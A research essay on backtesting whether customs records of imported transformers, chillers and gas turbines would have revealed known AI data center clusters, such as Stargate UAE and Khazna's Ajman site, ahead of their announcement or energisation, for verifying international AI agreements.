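# Testing whether equipment imports would have revealed known AI clusters in advance

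## Why test equipment imports against known AI clusters

Large AI clusters are sites that hold thousands of specialised chips for training and running AI models. The biggest draw as much power as a city and need transformers, switchgear and cooling plant on a similar scale. Much of that equipment is imported, and customs authorities record it. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed that governments could use these records to look for undeclared facilities, meaning computing sites that the owner or host state has not disclosed to a body entitled to know about them or under an agreement that requires disclosure. Nobody appears to have published a full test of whether the records would reveal even publicly known sites.

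Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, is a convenient case for testing whether customs figures would have revealed a cluster in advance. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the ground-breaking in May 2025, as the start of a planned five-gigawatt campus. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The plan may change, since The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes a quiet rethink after the Iran war.

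### From the grid connection to the cooling plant

Grid power usually reaches a site of this size at a hundred thousand volts or more, because high voltage wastes less energy in the lines. A high-voltage transformer, which can weigh hundreds of tonnes, lowers the voltage to a level that cables can carry around the campus. Switchgear, a bank of heavy-duty breakers in metal cabinets, splits the supply into branches and cuts off any branch that develops a fault. Smaller transformers beside each hall lower the voltage again, to a few hundred volts, for the servers. A developer that can't get a grid connection, or doesn't want to wait for one, can burn gas in its own turbines at the site. The turbines replace the power line, but most of the equipment downstream stays the same.

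The servers turn nearly all the electricity into heat. Air or liquid carries the heat to chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, and cooling towers or fans release it outdoors. Cooling also uses power, so engineers distinguish IT power, which the computers alone use, from facility power, which covers the whole site, including cooling and losses.

The kind of cooling equipment a site needs depends on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, uses 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as a benchmark. Those chips give off about 10 megawatts of heat, and a site that size needs arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. At a tenth of that size, suppliers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At a hundredth, the whole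 facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Stargate UAE is a hundred times the size of the 10-megawatt benchmark, so it needs industrial-scale cooling equipment.

How much of this appears in customs records varies by country. Only a few companies in the world build large gas turbines, so most countries import them. More companies make high-voltage transformers, but many countries still import them. Many countries assemble their own switchgear, small transformers and chillers, so their customs records show only imported parts, or nothing. Concrete and steelwork are mostly local. Servers almost always come from abroad and are the most direct evidence of a cluster, but they are compact and valuable, which makes them attractive to smuggle. Power and cooling equipment is harder to hide because it is bulky (a transformer can weigh 200 tonnes), but it is less direct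 evidence because utilities, factories and hospitals buy the same machines.

### From a shipment to a statistic

When a transformer is imported, the importer or a customs broker files a declaration giving its value, weight, origin and HS code. HS codes come from the Harmonized System, the international product classification that customs authorities use. The first six digits mean the same thing everywhere. For example, 8504.23 covers liquid-insulated transformers rated above 10,000 kilovolt-amperes. The customs or statistics office adds up all the declarations for each code, month and partner country, and publishes the totals weeks or months later. An analyst looking for data centers would group several HS codes, such as those for transformers, turbines and chillers, into an equipment basket and add their totals to get one import signal.

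Adding up the import records discards most of what an investigator would want to know. Suppose a hypothetical country's monthly imports under 8504.23 suddenly rise from their usual $20 million to $60 million. The extra $40 million might have gone to a data center, but it might equally have gone to an aluminium smelter or to substations for a growing suburb, because the published table doesn't identify the buyer.

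Two other kinds of record fill some of the gaps. One is mirror data, which are exporting countries' records of sales to a country, used in place of that country's own import records. They help when the importer publishes late or leaves lines blank. They matter more if the importer has something to hide, because a government that doctors its own statistics can't change Germany's or South Korea's. Import and export records seldom match exactly, even when both countries report honestly, because importers usually count freight and insurance in the value and exporters usually don't. Exporters also sometimes list a trading hub as the destination when the goods are only passing through it.

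The other record is the bill of lading, a shipping document for one consignment that usually names the shipper, the recipient, the goods and their weight. It can identify the buyer, unless the named recipient is a freight agent. Data firms sell details from the manifests of ships arriving in the United States, but importers can ask customs to withhold their names. Many other countries release no such data.

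Timing also limits how much warning any of these records can give. The manufacturer learns of an order first, sometimes years ahead. Customs officers see the machine when it arrives, and outsiders see it only when the monthly total is published. That can still be before the computers switch on, but it is much less clear that it would be before the public announcement, because a developer can announce a campus before the heavy equipment has left the factory.

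### What the proposals claim

The idea of monitoring procurement comes from nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how intelligence agencies track nuclear-relevant trade through human sources, intercepted shipments and shared intelligence. An appendix applies the method to AI. To find chips running at undeclared data centers, one could monitor purchases of the equipment used to build and operate such facilities. This is one bullet point in a list that also includes satellites and short-notice inspections. Baker presents the scheme to show that verification *could* rely mainly on methods with a successful history, and says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

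One of Baker's own examples raises the question of how successful import tracking has been. Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral that can shield against radiation, between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration, and the Syrian agency stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The IAEA cited all this in concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. However, Baker also records that Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about the reactor only after Israel had bombed it. The purchases helped to establish what the building had been, but there is no sign that they led anyone to it. Monthly import totals would also omit the revealing details, which came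 from the documents for individual shipments.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the idea tested here. It lists customs data analysis among ten verification methods, in the group that a state can use without the suspect's permission. Under its proposal, a sudden surge in a region's imports of advanced chips "or other critical components", far beyond what its declared facilities are known to need, would indicate a violation. That seems reasonable for chips. It would be much harder to apply to transformers, because the analyst would have to know the needs of every utility and factory in the region as well as those of the declared data centers. The paper's precedent doesn't quite fit either, since the American Blue Lantern programme checks individual arms sales before and after shipment and doesn't use jumps in total trade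 to detect violations.

The evasions they list, however, support monitoring power equipment more strongly than their own argument does. They suggest that a state could get round customs monitoring by making its own chips or using older ones, but it would still need transformers and chillers. Older chips would increase that need, because they generally use more electricity for the same work.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that even coarse information about a country's electrical infrastructure can help reveal data centers missing from its official declarations. The paper also raises a concern about secrecy, because a detailed map of the grid would show an attacker what to target. It sketches a way for two states to compare a declared grid with an outside estimate inside a secure computer, but concedes that cleverly chosen questions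 might still extract secrets. Trade statistics avoid some of this difficulty because they are already public.

Harack and colleagues also explain why it is hard to prove that no hidden site exists, and offer a partial remedy. If the world's supply of a key input is known, each unit traced to a declared use leaves fewer that could supply a hidden site. This works reasonably well for AI chips, which have few makers. I doubt anyone has a comparable count of electrical transformers, most of which have nothing to do with computing.

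*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private paperwork could help expose a hidden data center, because data centers need many specialised components besides chips. Suppliers' order records would also give earlier warning than customs data. However, the paper lists this method among fifteen supplementary mechanisms that it describes as very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent. The method's value may be that it makes evasion harder. For example, a builder who hides a data center underwater has to hire one of the few companies that know how, and someone there may reveal the project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on sales records, but those of chip makers and distributors.

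None of these proposals includes a measured detection rate for equipment imports. They rest on reasoning and precedent. Testing of satellite imagery is a little further along. Koopmanschap and Barten report results for an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They caution that this is a single analysis, but it gives others a figure to improve on. Satellite images can also show that a row of cooling towers is too large for the small building beside it, whereas customs data list the cooling equipment without the building.

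Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that searching for secret data centers is the right priority. They would mainly track AI chips, whose supply chain is narrow. They also expect advances in distributed training to let many separate sites train a model together. If that happens, a violator could spread training over sites too small to need a conspicuous power transformer. Import monitoring therefore relies on violators building large, concentrated sites.

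### Why begin with clusters that nobody hid

The easiest way to test whether equipment imports can reveal AI clusters in advance is a backtest, which runs a detection rule on past data, using only what was available at the time, to see whether it would have flagged a known event. Public clusters are suitable for this because they have known locations, approximate sizes and dates. Undeclared facilities are not, because if the rule flags a site and no data center is ever found, the rule may have been wrong or the data center may still be undiscovered.

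We would learn more from a failure in this test than from a success. If a rule misses a gigawatt campus whose builders bought their equipment openly, it has little chance of catching a builder who splits orders between front companies. Catching the campus is easier, so a success would not show that the rule also works when builders hide their purchases.

Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable" warning, and a backtest can measure both qualities. It measures earliness as warning time, the interval from the day an import signal could first be read to the reference date, which is the date of the event the signal is meant to precede. Wasil and colleagues use "reliable" to mean a high chance of detecting a violation. A rule that raises an alarm every month would meet that standard, so the test also needs negative controls, countries and periods with no known large cluster,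 to count false alarms.

It also matters which question the rule is used to answer. The easiest is whether a boom is under way. Adding up imports of the equipment basket across many countries might answer that, but so would reading the companies' own announcements. The total is therefore mainly useful as a check on the basket, and even then a rise in value may only mean that transformers have become more expensive.

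The customs proposal depends on the harder question of whether a particular country has a large build. To answer it, the rule has to separate one project from everything else the country is buying. A gigawatt of equipment that would stand out in a small importer's figures could go unnoticed in a large importer's, so a good result in one country is weak evidence that the rule would work in another.

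National import totals don't show where in a country a site is. A bill of lading might name a recipient or a port, which narrows the search but doesn't give an address. The chip data show how wide the gap can be between knowing who owns hardware and knowing where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78%) to the companies that own them, while its catalogue of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15%. An import alarm for a whole country would also leave the site's location unknown, though satellite analysts could use it to decide which country to search first.

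## Choosing the clusters and fixing their dates

A backtest needs a list of clusters, with a size and a set of dates for each. The best public starting point is Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, which holds 96 sites and 576 dated records of their progress. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that other public directories vary in completeness and accuracy, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based tracking to companies instead of publishing it. The study is also a second source on one UAE cluster, though its author contributed to Epoch AI's database.

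### Finding, sizing and dating a site

Epoch AI finds most sites in the database through company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other databases, then uses satellite images to find their exact locations. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus cluster nearby.

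Finding a site without a tip is harder. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, even very large data centers may look too generic to identify unless the analyst already knows where they are. Once analysts have a candidate site, they look for outdoor or rooftop cooling units, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

Analysts also use the cooling units to make a rough estimate of a cluster's size. They count the units, estimate the capacity of each from features such as the number and width of its fans, and use the total to calculate the power of the computers. At Google's site in Omaha, they calculated that seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI estimates that 80% fall within a factor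 of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 megawatts probably has between about 70 and 140. Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts applied the cooling-tower model to units that turned out to be air-cooled condensers, and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Construction is easier to date than operation. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that are coarse but show land clearing and new roofs. Ordinary photographs don't show whether computers are drawing power, so analysts infer this from other evidence. Globaïa's *Datacenter buildout* (2026), which republishes the database, contains several examples. At Alibaba's Zhangbei site in northern China, some chillers had snow in their fan openings in December 2025, which suggested that those units were idle and the clear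 ones were running. Microsoft finished a building in San Antonio before its substation was ready, so the analysts dated the start of operation to July 2024, when they believed the substation was complete. For an xAI cluster in Atlanta, they had little more than a February 2025 news report, and they marked the date as tentative.

Such dates could easily be wrong by a few months, which matters if the warning time is only a few months, so it is safer to record a range. For a CoreWeave building in Norway, one entry records the start of construction in January 2024, and the next records that it appeared to be operating in July 2025. The second entry gives the latest plausible date for energisation but doesn't show how much earlier it might have happened. Thermal images may eventually narrow these ranges. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can take them at a resolution of up to 3.5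 metres, though the Federation of American Scientists study mentions it only as a subject for future work.

There is often less evidence for clusters outside the United States. American developers file permits that can show the number of buildings and generators, but publication rules vary widely between countries. The database has one high-resolution image of Stargate UAE, for example.

### What the list leaves out

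On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* puts the November 2025 estimate at 15%, the same figure as in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey. The list of known clusters therefore changes from one version to the next, as trade statistics do, so a tester should save a dated copy before starting.

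The missing share, somewhere between a fifth and 70%, can make a correct alarm look false. In a hypothetical case, imports of transformers and chillers jump in a country with no listed site, and the equipment goes to a 150-megawatt cluster that nobody has written about. The tester would record a false alarm because the list was incomplete, even though the rule was right. The opposite mistake, which is harder to notice, occurs when the rule raises no alarm while an unlisted cluster is being built, and the tester counts the miss as a correct negative.

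The 46% is a worldwide share of computing capacity, so it doesn't give the chance that the list has missed a site in a particular country. Epoch AI expects the gaps to include obscure sites and many below 100 megawatts. It also deliberately concentrates on data centers that start operating in 2024 or later, and leaves out planned ones until construction has begun. Its size threshold is lower outside the United States, to give a better global balance, so the smallest listed sites are not comparable between countries. The tester therefore needs a single minimum size for every country. A hundred megawatts of facility power would be a reasonable choice, because the list is least complete below that.

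Someone who hasn't seen the alarms should search for clusters with equal effort in every country and period in the test. Looking only where unexplained alarms went off biases the result, because some searches will find clusters that turn false alarms into hits, while the clusters that the rule missed stay unlisted. Doubtful cases can be recorded as unresolved.

### Which date the signal has to beat

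Whether an import signal counts as early depends on the reference date. The announcement is when the public learns of the cluster. Ground-breaking is when excavation starts and becomes visible in satellite images. Energisation is when the site first draws power for its computers.

The gap between these dates is large for Stargate UAE, which its developers announced in May 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the database's page on the site, dates the first land clearing to 9 June 2025 and projects that 200 megawatts will be operational in December 2026. Suppose, again with invented dates, that the transformers for those 200 megawatts arrived in December 2025 and the customs office published the monthly total in March 2026. The signal would come ten months after the announcement and nine months after the land clearing, but nine months before energisation. Newspaper readers would already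 have known about the cluster, but an inspector would still have had plenty of time to reach the site before the computers started.

For undeclared facilities, energisation is the most important date, because there is no announcement to compare against and the warning has to leave time to act. The tester should also record ground-breaking, because after that date an import signal adds to satellite monitoring only if nobody is already watching the site, though this will often be the case. For most projects, the hardest test is whether the signal comes before the announcement. Passing it would show that the data contained something the public didn't know. The tester should calculate warning time against all three dates, but name energisation as the main one before seeing any import figures, to avoid the temptation to choose whichever date makes the rule look best.

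Stargate UAE is hard to date because nobody has yet reported its energisation. In October 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that the developers spoke of delivery in 2026. In December 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the target only as some time before the end of the year.

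The entry for 1 December 2026 on Epoch AI's page is a forecast, although it is written in the present tense (two buildings "are operational"). The group last updated the page on 18 November 2026, when it listed the site's current power as zero and the latest image was a year old. In that image the buildings looked three to six months behind a similar one in Ajman, but construction seemed to be going faster. The image also predates the 2026 report in The Straits Times that the UAE was rethinking the project after Iranian attacks. Any warning time measured against the site's energisation date is provisional until someone confirms that the site is running.

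Large sites also start up in stages, which companies do not always explain, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out. That launch post forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater would be operational in March 2026 and the whole site in September 2027. A single date for the site could therefore be 18 months off for some of the equipment, so each phase needs its own row in the test table. The database's median forecast for the rest of Stargate UAE's gigawatt is January 2028, so that row can't be finished yet.

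### Ajman, where the dates kept moving

Khazna Data Centers, the company developing Stargate UAE, is also building a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, a small emirate near Dubai. The Federation of American Scientists study compares a series of satellite images of the Ajman site with the company's statements.

The first image, from 3 May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. It was taken five months before the data center was announced, but the site lies beside a housing development, and nothing the study describes in the image would have let an analyst identify what the yards were for. By 14 October, a free Sentinel-2 image showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside it. Khazna announced the project a day or two later. The Federation gives the date as 15 October, while EtihadWE's *Khazna announces the UAE's first AI-optimised data center*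 (2024), the copy on the site's electricity supplier's website, gives 16 October. According to the announcement, work had already broken ground, which is consistent with the image.

Its completion date is more confusing. In the announcement, Khazna promised completion in 15 months and also operation by the third quarter of 2025, but 15 months from October 2024 is January 2026. The two dates would fit if Khazna was counting from a start around June 2024, which the May image makes plausible, but the announcement includes no explanation. MEED's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* (2024) repeated the 15 months. In March 2025, MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* gave the end of 2025 as the expected completion date. In April 2025 the company gave December 2026, as MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* reported. In about six months,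 the date had moved back by more than a year. The new date may also cover less of the project, because it applied only to an "initial project phase". In October 2025, Barakat (2025), writing for S&P Global, still expected the site to become operational by 2026.

The images contradict another claim in the same April statement, which is reproduced in Mid-East.Info's *Khazna Expands Infrastructure to Accelerate UAE's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It says that the steel structures were "now complete". In an image taken on 3 April, 18 days before the press release, the foundations were unfinished and the eastern end was still bare ground. That image alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a busy site can change a lot in 18 days. But images from 28 May and 10 June show what look like concrete slabs being laid over the foundation layer, and in late August the easternmost part still had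 no frame. The Federation of American Scientists study concludes that the steel was only nearing completion around August. Its author allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", in which case the claim might be true but still wouldn't help date the frame.

These discrepancies could decide the result of a backtest. If an analyst could first have read an import alarm for Ajman in November 2025, it would have come too late when measured against the original target of the third quarter of 2025, but would have given 13 months' warning when measured against December 2026. The second result is closer to the truth, since the November 2025 image showed the roof still under construction, but a tester who copied the date from the 2024 announcement would have recorded a failure.

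Company dates therefore need independent checks. Images can confirm ground-breaking and the main stages of construction. The electricity supplier or a thermal image would be better evidence of energisation than the developer. Typical building times also help, and the Federation of American Scientists study gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning for most data centers. If the concept was no older than the October 2024 announcement, that range runs from April 2026 to April 2027, so the original target should have looked optimistic from the start.

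The tester can use all of this later evidence to set the reference date, because that date is used to score the detection rule and should be as accurate as possible. The rule itself must use only data that was available at the time.

### A row of the test table

The table below shows the row for Ajman, turned on its side. Epoch AI labels its owner and user entries as confident, likely or speculative, but it does not label dates, so the tester has to grade them. Here "high" means that either an image or two agreeing sources support the entry, "medium" that it needs some interpretation, and "low" that it is based on a plan or forecast.

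| Field | Entry | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and phase | Khazna QAJ1, Ajman, initial phase | MEED | High |
| Power | 100 MW for the whole site, probably IT power (20 halls of 5 MW); share in the initial phase unknown | EtihadWE | Medium |
| Ground-breaking | Between 3 May and 14 October 2024 | Federation of American Scientists | High |
| Announcement | 15 or 16 October 2024 | Federation of American Scientists; EtihadWE | High |
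| Steel frame complete | Late August 2025 at the earliest | Federation of American Scientists | Medium |
| Cooling units on site | To be dated from later images | None yet | None yet |
| Energisation | Due December 2026, not yet confirmed | MEED; Epoch AI | Low |

The line for cooling units helps check whether an import surge belonged to the site. Imported chillers have to clear customs before installation. For example, the records in Globaïa's copy list 30 chillers at a site in Melbourne in October 2025 and 53 in May 2026. If those chillers were imported, the last 23 probably entered Australia before or during that interval. A surge in chiller imports that began in June 2026 would have to belong to another project or a later expansion.

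### Choosing countries with nothing to find

The test includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and the United States because they have publicly known clusters. These countries can be used to measure how often the rule detects a cluster, but not its false-alarm rate, which is the number of alarms in periods without a large cluster divided by the number of such periods. If every period in the test contains a large cluster, the rate is undefined because the denominator is zero.

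The UAE comes close to this. Khazna was building in Ajman from 2024. According to MEED, it had broken ground by April 2025 on two more sites in Abu Dhabi, totaling 60 megawatts. The Stargate announcement followed in May. An alarm in almost any month since then could be credited to a data center, even if a desalination plant had bought the transformers.

Earlier years in the same country share a customs office and many of the same industries, but they are weak negative controls. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so an empty record for 2021 to 2023 is little evidence that none opened then. MEED reports that Khazna had 40 megawatts in 2020 and had passed its 300-megawatt target by the end of 2023. Some of that growth came from a merger that brought existing data centers under one owner, but any new halls would have needed chillers and switchgear. Those halls may not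 have run AI or been individually large, but their imports would look much the same as an AI cluster's.

Other countries in the same months make better controls in one respect, because they face the same world prices and shipping delays. They should also resemble the country under test in how much equipment they import, how much they make at home and how quickly they publish their figures. Oman and Kuwait would be natural candidates for the UAE, provided a search finds no large cluster in either. Like the UAE, both are hot Gulf states that need chillers, power plants and desalination. The United States has no such match, because no country without large data centers buys electrical equipment on a comparable scale. The tester would have to use earlier American years instead, although the country had data centers then too.

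Some of the controls should be countries where false alarms are most likely, such as those opening smelters or extending their grids. A rule tested only on small economies where nobody is building anything will look more reliable than it would be in real use. One solution is to draw most of the controls at random from all countries above a certain level of equipment imports, then add a few with known power or industrial projects and report their results separately. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare undeclared facilities are.

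Control periods must also exclude any time when a cluster was being built. Equipment reaches a site months before the cluster is switched on, so a country that switches one on in 2026 is not a clean control for 2025. The tester should fix the list of controls before looking at the import data, because someone who has already seen a spike in Kuwait has a motive to exclude Kuwait. Each control gets its own row in the table, with a note of who searched for clusters, where and when. If a later version of the database shows that a control contained a large cluster, the tester should reclassify it, whether or not the rule raised an alarm there.

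## Estimating what a cluster should import

An alarm rule is triggered by a rise in imports, so a tester needs to know roughly how large a rise one cluster would cause. None of the monitoring proposals includes a figure, but public sources allow an estimate. Working out how much equipment the site needs is ordinary engineering. The cost of the imported share is much less certain, because makers of large transformers and chillers rarely publish their prices.

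### How much equipment a site needs

Companies often announce a cluster's power in megawatts without explaining whether they mean IT power or facility power. Epoch AI converts between the two with a peak overhead, which is the most power the site can draw divided by the most its computers can draw:

*facility power = IT power × peak overhead*

Epoch AI uses an overhead of 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. Average overheads tend to be a little lower (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), but the equipment has to handle the hottest days, when cooling works hardest. A site announced at 200 megawatts could therefore have a facility power of 200, 240 or 280 megawatts, a 40% difference before counting any other uncertainty.

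Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure that includes current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. The power factor is the useful fraction, so dividing megawatts by it gives MVA. A site also needs spare transformers, so that one failure doesn't stop the computers, and a full set at every stage where the voltage drops:

*transformer capacity = facility power ÷ power factor × (1 + spare share) × number of voltage stages*

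A site with 200 megawatts of facility power needs about 632 MVA of transformer capacity, assuming a power factor of 0.95 and 50% spare capacity. Both assumptions are plausible, but they aren't measurements from a real site. The load is about 211 MVA, and the spare capacity raises the required capacity to 316 MVA at each of two stages. The grid connection could use three 105 MVA transformers, any two of which can carry the whole load, while the stage beside the halls would use more than a hundred small units. On the same assumptions, a one-gigawatt site needs 3,158 MVA across both stages.

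The amount of spare capacity affects the estimate more than the power factor does. A campus that installs six transformers where five would be enough has 20% spare capacity, and one that duplicates every transformer has 100%. For the 200-megawatt site, the total is therefore between 253 and 421 MVA per stage. A campus with an intermediate voltage needs a third set of transformers.

The cooling load lies between IT power and facility power, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. With an overhead of 1.2, the 200-megawatt site has 167 megawatts of IT power, so its cooling plant must remove between 167 and 200 megawatts of heat. Contracting Business' *Johnson Controls Highlights Data Center Cooling Innovations at AHR 2026* (2026) describes a new 3.5-megawatt chiller for large campuses. The site would need roughly 50 to 60 of these, excluding spares, and a one-gigawatt site would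 need about 240 to 290. The manufacturer also previewed a 10-megawatt model, which would reduce the number needed at the 200-megawatt site to about 20.

The number of chillers a cluster needs also depends on the weather, because a chiller removes less heat in a Gulf summer than in a Norwegian one. Epoch AI found that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to double what its model predicts, depending on the chosen operating conditions.

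Turbines are the simplest item to estimate. A site that generates all its own power needs enough turbines to cover its facility power plus a margin, and a site that runs on grid power needs none. With a 20% margin, the two example sites would need 240 megawatts and 1.2 gigawatts of turbines.

### What the equipment costs

The import value follows from one more formula:

*import value = capacity × unit price × share imported*

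Published price data are best for gas turbines. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* (2026) forecasts $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027. That is 195% above the 2019 price, which implies about $200 per kilowatt then. Much of the rise is recent. According to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), the American manufacturer GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

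Customs values follow these prices with a delay. An importer normally declares what the buyer paid, and turbine buyers agree on much of the price years before delivery. A turbine imported in 2026 may therefore be declared at a price set before the surge. Reasonable customs values are $200 per kilowatt in the low case, $400 in the central case and $600 in the high case.

Transformer prices are harder to find. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* gives upwards of $4,500 for a 100-kilovolt-ampere unit, the size that serves a few American houses. That is at least $45 per kilovolt-ampere. The transformers at a cluster's grid connection have a thousand times the capacity. Larger machines usually cost less per unit of capacity, but high-voltage insulation and custom design raise the price.

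The other approach starts from the cost of the whole site. Epoch AI estimates $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $26 billion for servers and networking, and $12 billion for construction, including the building, land and utility works. One gigawatt of facility power at an overhead of 1.2 supports 833 megawatts of IT power, so the site would cost $31.7 billion, including $10 billion for construction. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on estimates by the brokerage Bernstein, attributes about 5% of total spending to transformers, 4% to cooling, and 6% to generators and turbines. Five percent of $31.7 billion is $1.6 billion, which over 3,158 MVA comes to about $500 per kilovolt-ampere, or 11 times the price of the small green box.

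The two figures can't both be right for the same equipment, and two other reports suggest that the higher one covers more than transformers. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, an advocacy group for American manufacturers, puts all electrical infrastructure at less than 10% of a data center's construction costs. If those costs exclude servers, as Epoch AI's do, the entire electrical system of the one-gigawatt site would cost less than $1 billion. *Supply chain* (2026), by the construction consultancy Linesight, provides a looser check. It estimates that equipment with long delivery times makes up 35–40% of capital spending on projects of this kind, which would be $3.5–4 billion of the $10 billion of construction. Bernstein's shares for generators and turbines, transformers, cooling and backup power supplies add up to more than that,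 at 19% of the cost of the whole site, or $6 billion.

The central case should therefore be closer to the lower figure. Doubling the small unit's price gives $90 per kilovolt-ampere. That figure is a guess, and a tester who can get a manufacturer's quotation should use that instead.

The cost of $44 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI gave when it launched its database is almost exactly the current figure once the units match. The $44 billion was per gigawatt of server power, and Epoch AI estimates that IT power is 1.14 times server power. Dividing by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the older figure doesn't provide a separate high case.

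Bernstein's 4% for all air and liquid cooling comes to $1.27 billion at the one-gigawatt site. Besides chillers, that presumably includes pumps, air handlers and the plumbing that carries liquid to the chips. The estimates below assume chillers account for a quarter of this amount in the low case, half in the central case and all of it in the high case.

The share of equipment imported varies by country. PwC's *Delivering resilient power value chains in the Middle East* cites a claim by Siemens Energy, a manufacturer, that American factories meet only 20% of American transformer demand. That suggests an import share of 80%, which is the central case for transformers; the low and high cases are 50% and 100%. Chillers are more often assembled locally, so their three cases are 25%, 50% and 100%, but these figures are invented. The estimate treats turbines as fully imported, which is true of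 most countries but not of the United States.

The table gives the resulting import values in millions of dollars. Totals come from unrounded figures.

| | 200 MW: low | Central | High | 1 GW: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 14 | 45 | 317 | 71 | 227 | 1,583 |
| Chillers | 16 | 63 | 253 | 79 | 317 | 1,267 |
| Total for a grid-fed site | 30 | 109 | 570 | 150 | 544 | 2,850 |
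| Turbines, if on site | 48 | 96 | 144 | 240 | 480 | 720 |
| Total with turbines | 78 | 205 | 714 | 390 | 1,024 | 3,570 |

For a grid-fed site, the high case is 19 times the low one. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, because every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction. Even so, the range is wide enough to change the test's result in some countries, where an extra $30 million of imports might go unnoticed but an extra $570 million would be obvious. A tester should therefore check whether the rule would catch the low case as well as the central one.

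The one-gigawatt columns are five times the 200-megawatt ones. Real costs don't rise in exact proportion to capacity, as Epoch AI noted when it scaled an earlier cost model from 100 megawatts to a gigawatt. In the table's central case, a grid-fed gigawatt site imports $544 million of transformers and chillers, which is less than 2% of its total cost. Servers and networking account for about two-thirds.

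### When the equipment arrives

Delivery times are now too long for building schedules. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) put the average American delivery time for large power transformers at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, after a fall of 10 weeks. Switchgear took 44 weeks. In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers. PwC reports that transformers in the Middle East often take more than 24 months and that large ones can take five years.

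Some sources give shorter lead times. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* quotes Patrick Tarver, a broker who denies that there is a shortage and offers substation transformers in 12 to 14 months. He has a financial interest in this claim, and his estimate excludes the time before the buyer approves the engineering drawings. He also argues that utilities wait so long partly because their approved-supplier lists exclude faster factories. If he is right, a developer with looser rules could get equipment much sooner than average. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives lead times of up to 50 weeks for transformers in North America, though that may refer to smaller units.

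Chillers arrive faster. Linesight puts worldwide lead times for chillers, air handlers and cooling towers at about 20 to 43 weeks. In a separate article, Linesight (2026) reports that chillers often take more than a year in Asia and the Pacific.

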